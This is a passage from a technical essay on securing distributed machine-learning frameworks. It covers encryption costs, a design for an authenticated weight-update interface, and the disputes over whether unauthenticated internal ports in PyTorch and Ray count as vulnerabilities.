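All these methods assume that the machines at both ends can be trusted. secureTF, which Quoc, Gregor and colleagues described in a January 2021 paper, was an early attempt to run distributed TensorFlow on machines whose operator might be untrustworthy. It ran unmodified TensorFlow programs inside enclaves, regions of memory that the processor hides even from the operating system. Before a process in an enclave receives any keys, the processor signs a statement identifying the program inside. Other processes can check this statement and refuse to communicate with altered software.

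secureTF belongs to a period when enclaves were small. The first generation of Intel's technology had less than 100 MB of protected memory in ordinary use, while one GPU's share of the 405-billion-weight model takes up about 50 GB. Later hardware protects whole virtual machines and some GPUs. An enclave shows that the expected program is running, but the expected program may be one that unpickles whatever it receives. NEAR AI's confidential mode had the same limit.

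### What encryption costs

According to vLLM's guide, PyTorch's developers left authorization out of its distributed features for performance reasons. Neither that guide nor Ray's instructions for token authentication includes measurements of how much protection would reduce performance. According to Ray's TLS instructions, which give no figures, the overhead is large for small workloads and relatively smaller for large ones.

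Control messages and bulk data need separate treatment. One processor core on a recent server with built-in encryption instructions can plausibly encrypt 4 GB per second. At that speed, if the driver sends eight remote workers a 10 KB command 50 times a second, encrypting the eight copies takes about 20 microseconds of each 20-millisecond step, or 0.1%, which is too little to notice.

Opening a TLS connection adds more overhead because the two sides have to exchange keys and check signatures, which takes at least one extra network round trip. A program that keeps its connections open has this overhead only once per connection. If it opens a new connection for every tiny call, the set-up may take longer than the call, which may partly explain Ray's warning about small workloads.

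Weights and gradients are much larger. Each GPU's 50 GB share of the model would take one core 12.5 seconds to encrypt, while a 400-gigabit network link could carry it in one second. To encrypt data as fast as the link can carry it, the machine would need 12 or 13 cores for each GPU, or about 100 for all eight. Fast networks also let GPUs exchange data without passing it through the CPUs, and encryption in software would force the data back through them.

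Some network cards can encrypt traffic in hardware, which avoids most of the overhead of encrypting it in software. Without such cards, a reasonable compromise is to encrypt the commands, isolate the network that carries the tensors, and check the tensors when they arrive. Performance is a good reason not to encrypt every gradient in software, but it does little to justify accepting unauthenticated commands.

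### A weight-update interface, step by step

The same division works for a service that receives new weights from a trainer after each round of reinforcement learning. The trainer sends short commands to the driver through gRPC, and the weights travel to the sixteen workers over a separate, unencrypted network. The interface has two methods, `load_weights` and `status`.

1. *Connection.* The driver listens only on its private address, and a firewall admits only the trainer and the monitoring machine. Both sides use mutual TLS. Without the driver's check of certificates, an attacker who had entered any permitted machine could issue commands from any account on it. Without the trainer's check, an attacker who redirected the connection could collect the trainer's commands and return false confirmations.

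2. *Decoding.* Each command is a protocol buffer, a typed format. It contains a version number and, for each worker's piece of each tensor, the name, number type, shape and hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes). The driver refuses any command larger than 16 MB. If the commands were pickles, somebody with a stolen certificate could run any program on the driver. Without the size limit, they could fill its memory.

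3. *Dispatch.* The driver has a closed table with the two methods, and a second table that links them to the names in certificates. The trainer may call both, and the monitoring program may call only `status`. Without the second table, anyone who broke into the monitoring program could replace the model.

4. *Execution.* The driver checks that the version number is one higher than the current one, and that every name, type and shape matches the model. The workers then fetch the weights from an address that the operator has written in the server's settings, so that the command cannot name a different source. Each worker computes the hashes of what it received and compares them with the command. Without the hashes, an attacker on the unencrypted network could alter the weights in transit. A time limit ends an unfinished update and keeps the old weights. Without it, a trainer that crashed halfway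 could leave the service waiting.

5. *Reply.* The driver reports success only after all sixteen workers confirm the new version, and records which certificate the command came with. If it did not wait, some workers might use new weights while others used old ones, and the model would produce nonsense. The reply contains a version number and a result code, without detailed error messages, which could reveal file paths or settings to a caller who should not have them.

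Some network hardware lets a sender write directly into the receiver's memory, so in step 4 the worker has to end that access before it computes the hashes. Otherwise, the sender could change the weights after the check. The worker also can't hold unapproved weights on the GPU alongside the old ones, because each 80 GB GPU has only about 30 GB to spare and its share of the weights is 50 GB. It can instead hold the new weights in the machine's ordinary memory, which takes about 405 GB for eight GPUs, and copy them to the GPUs after the check. An operator without that much memory could pause the service and overwrite the old weights, but would have to reload them from disk if the check failed.

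If one core can hash 2 GB per second, checking a worker's share takes about 25 seconds, or about 3 seconds on eight cores. That is acceptable once per training round but would be far too slow for the gradients that workers exchange at every step.

An attacker who takes over the trainer can still send harmful weights with correct hashes, since the hashes show only that the weights are the ones the trainer announced. The driver could test the new model on a few questions before accepting it, but this would catch only crude changes. Anyone who can watch the unencrypted network can also copy the model, so if its weights are secret, the operator has to accept the overhead of encrypting that network too.

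The design protects only this one interface. If Ray manages the workers, anyone with the Ray token can submit a job that changes the weights directly in a worker's memory, so the token is as sensitive as the trainer's private key. If vLLM's own gRPC port is open, anyone who can reach it can pause or shut down the engine without a certificate, so the operator has to turn that port off.

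## Is code execution over an internal interface a vulnerability?

Operators have to add most of these protections themselves, because the frameworks' developers consider an open internal port a deployment mistake rather than a software flaw. A researcher who reports that a stranger can run code through such a port may be told that the software works as intended. Users may receive a fix, a warning or nothing, depending on whether that answer is right.

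### The maintainers' argument

The developers of TensorFlow, PyTorch, Ray and XGBoost (a library that trains models made of decision trees) have each published a security policy. Together, the policies amount to this argument:

1. The interface exists to run the work it receives.
2. The documentation reserves it for internal communication.
3. Checks on messages would slow the job down.
4. Operators must keep strangers off the network, so anyone who can reach the port is already trusted.
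5. A report that such a person can run code therefore describes intended behaviour.

Under TensorFlow's policy, its developers recognise a vulnerability only in a scenario that the policy describes as safe, and reporters must explain which of the policy's assumptions the attack violates. They do not count it as a vulnerability if one customer's model crashes a shared server, because operators can limit requests and restart servers. PyTorch's developers do not treat any topic in their advice on secure use as a vulnerability, and that advice covers the distributed features. Ray's policy divides responsibility for isolation between the developers who write Ray programs and the "platform providers" who run the machines.

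XGBoost's workers exchange numbers rather than programs, so its developers cannot defend code execution as an intended feature. XGBoost's *Security disclosure* instead gives performance as the reason that the module combining the workers' results will not support TLS authentication or encryption. A helper function in the library uses pickle to share Python objects, but training does not call it. The developers tell users to run distributed training on a secured network.

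Anyscale made the fullest case that such code execution is not a vulnerability in *Update on Ray CVEs* (30 November 2023), after researchers published five flaws in Ray. It called four of them bugs, not vulnerabilities. One allowed a malformed web address to run code through the dashboard. Anyscale fixed it, but argued that anyone able to send that request could also have submitted the same code as an ordinary job, so the bug gave them no additional privilege. Anyscale did not consider the fifth, Ray's lack of authentication, a bug.

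### Four contested reports

According to Arghire, a researcher reported CVE-2024-5480, a flaw in PyTorch's RPC package, to Huntr on 12 April 2024 and received $1,500. The complaint was that a worker could send the driver any function, including `eval`, through PythonUDF messages. Huntr, which also assigns CVE numbers, published the CVE on 6 June with the maximum score of 10.0. The UAE Cyber Security Council described the flaw as critical in an alert.

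On 11 June, Bonaccorso (2024), in *Bug#1072969*, reported the flaw as a grave bug in Debian, a Linux distribution. The published description implied that version 2.2.2 fixed it, but Bonaccorso could not find a fix among the changes and advised a colleague not to trust CVE descriptions. On 1 October, Bonaccorso closed the bug as a non-issue, citing PyTorch's policy, and hoped the CVE number would be rejected. According to NVD's change history, Huntr withdrew the number the next day, almost four months after it became public. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5480* (2024) shows that the score was removed.

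Huntr published CVE-2024-7804 on 20 March 2025, after withdrawing an earlier CVE for the decoding of the same PythonUDF messages, and rejected it twelve days later. OpenCVE's history shows two severity scores for the flaw, 9.8 and 2.6. The higher score is for an attacker on the network with no prior access. The lower is for an attacker who already has some access, needs a user's help, and can do only slight damage. The assumption about access is arguable, but the one about damage is hard to accept when the attacker can run any program.

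MITRE published CVE-2024-48063, a report about PyTorch's RemoteModule, on 29 October 2024. By 1 November it had added a note that several parties disputed that this was a flaw because the behaviour was intended, according to MITRE's record and its change history. Debian's security team asked MITRE to reject the CVE, as Huntr had rejected CVE-2024-5480, but the record is still public and tagged "disputed".

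These three reports describe closely related behaviour in one package, but two are marked "rejected" and one "disputed". The difference seems to come from who assigned the numbers rather than from anything in PyTorch, since Huntr assigned only the first two.

Bishop Fox (2023), a security company, told Anyscale on 28 August 2023 that Ray's dashboard and client did not authenticate callers (CVE-2023-48022). Another researcher, Bryce Bearchell, had sent two reports about the same behaviour to Huntr, which closed them in 2023 because Anyscale considered the behaviour intentional. But Huntr paid for a very similar PyTorch report in 2024.

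CVE-2023-48022 became public on 28 November 2023, according to NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), and Anyscale disputed it. MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) includes both Anyscale's position and CISA's score of 9.8. In December 2025 MITRE added Ray's new authentication tokens to its note on Anyscale's position but kept the "disputed" tag.

### What the purpose of an interface settles

Ray Jobs, PyTorch's RPC package and TensorFlow's server exist to run code that callers choose. PyTorch's developers could have blocked `eval`, as the description of CVE-2024-5480 implied they should, but a caller could have named another dangerous function. A strict list of allowed functions would have stopped researchers from sending their own. That report identified the wrong defect, and Huntr was right to withdraw it.

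The purpose of an interface does not determine who may use it, though. SSH exists to run commands on distant machines, but nobody would accept a version without a login. Bishop Fox made a similar complaint about Ray, classifying the flaw as missing authentication. The rejection of the PyTorch reports settled the complaint that callers may choose any function, but not whether callers should have to authenticate.

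Anyscale's point about privilege holds for the malformed web address, which gave a caller nothing that the Jobs interface did not already offer. But it is circular as a defence of the Jobs interface itself, since a stranger has the privilege of submitting jobs only because Ray does not check who is calling.

PyTorch's policy also applies the argument to components with a narrower purpose. It describes c10d, the RPC package and TCPStore together as executing the workload they receive, but TCPStore is a key-value store, and no user needs it to accept entries from strangers.

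### Whether users know, and what the defaults tell them

The CVE rules let assigners exempt an insecure default only if it is well documented and widely known. The maintainers' policies mostly meet the first condition. Bishop Fox notes that, after the disclosure, Anyscale added warnings about exposing Ray's services, so the documentation was weaker when the dispute began.

The second condition is harder to meet. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reports that the industry experts Oligo consulted had not known that the dashboard contained a Jobs interface, but it doesn't say how many were asked. The thousands of Ray servers that Oligo found on the internet are better evidence, although some operators may have known the risk and ignored it.

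The maintainers can reply that they cannot make people read a security policy, and that only the operator knows which machines belong on the network. This is a fair reply to a company with a platform team, but less fair to someone who never chose the component. People who run vLLM may not know that it starts a TCPStore, and have little reason to read PyTorch's policy. Even the vLLM and PyTorch developers disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability that the store ignored the configured address.

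People who skip the documentation get the default settings. If an interface is for internal use only, the natural default is to listen on loopback until the operator chooses a network, as llama.cpp's RPC server does. A job that spans several machines cannot use loopback, so developers have to require an address. But TCPStore listens on every network interface even when the job runs on one machine and no other computer needs to connect. That default contradicts the policy, and the policy's wording does not excuse it.

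### Two cases that test network trust

#### A developer's laptop

A developer who runs Ray on a laptop with the dashboard bound to loopback is following the policy, since no other computer can connect to it. A web page can still submit a job through the developer's browser, as in CVE-2025-62593.

Anyscale accepted the report, released a fix and thanked the researchers, although the attacker's request arrives from a program on the trusted machine and a strict reading of "whoever can reach the port is trusted" would make this attack intended behaviour too. Saglam, meanwhile, repeated that running submitted code is "what Ray is for". The two positions are consistent if the test is whether a call gives the caller a power they lacked. A program that the developer started could already read the developer's files, so it gains nothing from Ray, whereas a web page gains all the access the developer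 has.

Ray's developers applied the same test to a weaker attack in February 2026. According to Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Affecting ray package* (2026), a web page could delete jobs or shut down services through a dashboard not protected by a token, and the developers fixed this in version 2.54.0. Anyone who connects directly to the same dashboard can do far more, by design.

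The advisory for the browser attack, which GitLab reproduces, attributes the vulnerability to Ray's "longstanding decision" not to authenticate the Jobs interface. This seems right, because the header check was a substitute for authentication. When a system relies entirely on the network for protection, its security depends on every program that could be tricked into sending it a request, including browsers, which are easy to trick.

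#### A cluster that two teams share

Suppose two teams share a Ray cluster. One team trains on medical records that the other must not see. A member of the second team submits a job that reads the records from a machine's disk.

Nobody broke into the cluster, and both teams had permission to use it. Ray's policy makes developers responsible for deciding which applications need separate clusters, and TensorFlow's developers do not treat a lack of isolation as a vulnerability. The incident is a serious flaw in the organisation's deployment, but it is hard to describe as a flaw in Ray under the CVE definition, which is based on breaches of a security policy, because Ray's developers never promised isolation within a cluster.

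If the organisation follows the maintainers' advice and splits the machines into two clusters of eight, a job that needs ten machines cannot run on either, even while the other team's machines are idle. Sharing resources is one of the reasons for using Ray, so organisations have a strong incentive to ignore the advice. Adding authentication to a shared cluster would not solve the problem, because both teams are legitimate callers. To keep the teams on one cluster, Ray would need to restrict what each team's code can read, which is a much larger change than adding a login.

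The two cases therefore lead to different answers. Trust in the network fails on the laptop because a stranger can act through a trusted program, and on the shared cluster because the organisation trusts people for one purpose but not for another.

### Whether performance explains the missing checks

The TensorFlow, PyTorch and XGBoost policies all cite performance, but none includes a measurement. This reason is most persuasive for XGBoost, whose module exists to combine large arrays of numbers quickly, because encryption in software could slow the transfer of those arrays considerably.

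Two processes can authenticate each other once, when they connect, and then send numbers unencrypted for hours. This would keep out a stranger who simply connects, but it would not stop someone who can alter traffic on the path. Commands are small enough that encrypting them usually adds little overhead.

Ray's history also weakens the argument. Anyscale said it left out authentication in 2023 because it feared that users would trust a mechanism that gave only a "facade of security" and neglect their networks, not because of speed. Oligo adds that Anyscale considered the feature complex and likely to break existing programs. The fear was reasonable, and vLLM's API key, which protects some paths and leaves others open, is a good example of such a mechanism. But Anyscale's own hosted clusters already had authentication, according to its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024). The company also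 conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised an optional feature, which arrived almost two years later.

Even if measurements confirmed a slowdown, an open port could still be unsafe. The developers would have accepted a known weakness in exchange for speed, a choice users may want to make themselves.

### What each label costs

Calling intended behaviour a vulnerability sends people looking for a patch. Several organisations supplied one for CVE-2024-5480 that does not seem to exist:

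- Benatto (2024), in *CVE-2024-5480 python-pytorch*, recorded version 2.2.2 as the fix for Red Hat.
- AhnLab's *PyTorch’s torch.distributed.rpc framework security update advisory* told users to install version 2.2.3 or 2.3.1.

PyTorch 2.6.0, released after all of these, still runs any function a caller names. An operator with an open port who followed either notice would have remained just as exposed, and might have wrongly believed the problem was fixed.

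The alert also reached people who had nothing to fix. In the PyTorch forum thread *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a user whose project relied on pretrained models upgraded from version 2.2.2 to 2.4.1 because a scanner had flagged the library, but the warning remained. PyTorch's developers explained that the CVE number had been withdrawn and that the distributed features belong in trusted environments, and the team that ran the scanner then removed the flag. Fedora's maintainer, Tom Rix, closed the entry that Benatto (2024) opened as *CVE-2024-5480 python-torch* because Fedora's version of PyTorch did not include the distributed features.

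Sources can still give conflicting or misleading information after a CVE number is withdrawn. Checkmarx's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command* scores the flaw 10 out of 10. GitLab's withdrawn entry for CVE-2024-7804 still shows a score of 9.8 and a message that no solution is available yet, which suggests that one is coming. For CVE-2024-48063, OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) lists 2.5.0 as the fixed version, while Debian lists its 2.6.0 package as vulnerable and rates the problem unimportant.

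Disputing that a flaw is a vulnerability can leave users without warning. According to Oligo, many scanners skip disputed CVEs, and OSV did not list CVE-2023-48022 when the ShadowRay attacks came to light. Some organisations did warn their users, including the University of California, San Francisco, which published *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in the Anyscale Ray AI Framework* after Bishop Fox's advisory. But Tenable's scanner check, *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024), dates from 19 April 2024, more than three weeks after Oligo reported the attacks and almost five months after the CVE number became public. OSV now lists the flaw as disputed.

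Even users who saw the record could misread it. It lists only Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the versions that Bishop Fox tested, although the Jobs interface had no built-in token until 2.52.0. A scanner that matched version numbers exactly would not have flagged the other versions before 2.52.0. The record also classifies the flaw as server-side request forgery, probably because Bishop Fox's original article swapped the numbers of two flaws until a correction on 4 December 2023.

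Both kinds of error come partly from looking for a faulty software version when the danger lies in an open port. Tenable's check contacts the dashboard over the network, and Tenable recommends reviewing the boundary around the cluster as the remedy. In March 2024, after Oligo's report, Anyscale released a similar tool that lists Ray's ports and has an outside server try to connect to them. This is more informative than checking a version number, though Anyscale warned that the tool could miss a port that a firewall forwards under another number, and that a positive result did not prove that Ray was answering.

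### Patching, declining and changing the default

The maintainers' decisions are more consistent than the labels. They have generally fixed flaws that violate the guarantees in their documentation and declined reports that dispute the guarantees themselves.

| Reported behaviour | Response | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's RPC package runs any function | No change | The policy describes it |
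| PyTorch's restricted loading mode runs code | Fixed in 2.6.0; a further flaw fixed in 2.10.0 | The policy called the mode secure |
| Ray accepts jobs from anyone who connects | Disputed, then optional tokens, then a gradual change of default | Years of exposed clusters |
| A web page can control Ray on a laptop | Fixed in 2.52.0 and 2.54.0 | An outsider crosses the boundary |
| XGBoost's workers do not authenticate one another | Declined | Performance |
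| vLLM's older engine decodes pickles from the primary machine | Accepted as a vulnerability, but not patched | Few users, and an invasive repair |

PyTorch's restricted loading mode is the clearest contrast with its RPC package. According to GCVE's *GHSA-53Q9-R3PM-6PQ6* (2025), the reporter of the loading flaw could cite PyTorch's statement that the mode was safe, and the developers fixed the flaw. GitLab lists a later flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which scored 8.8 and was fixed in version 2.10.0. A written policy can therefore help a reporter, since it also commits the developers to whatever they have called safe.

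vLLM's treatment of its older engine suggests a better label for the unresolved cases. Its developers acknowledged a vulnerability, declined to repair it, and told the remaining users to secure their networks. Those users have a number that scanners do not discount and a remedy that does not depend on a patch. PyTorch's developers could publish the same kind of notice for an RPC port open to strangers, without conceding that the package should refuse functions.

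Changing an insecure default protects users who don't read security policies or advisories. VulnCheck's 2025 report on Ray, CVE-2025-34351, focused on the default by classifying disabled token authentication as the weakness, rather than Ray's ability to run jobs. Anyscale could accept that finding without changing its view of what Ray is for.
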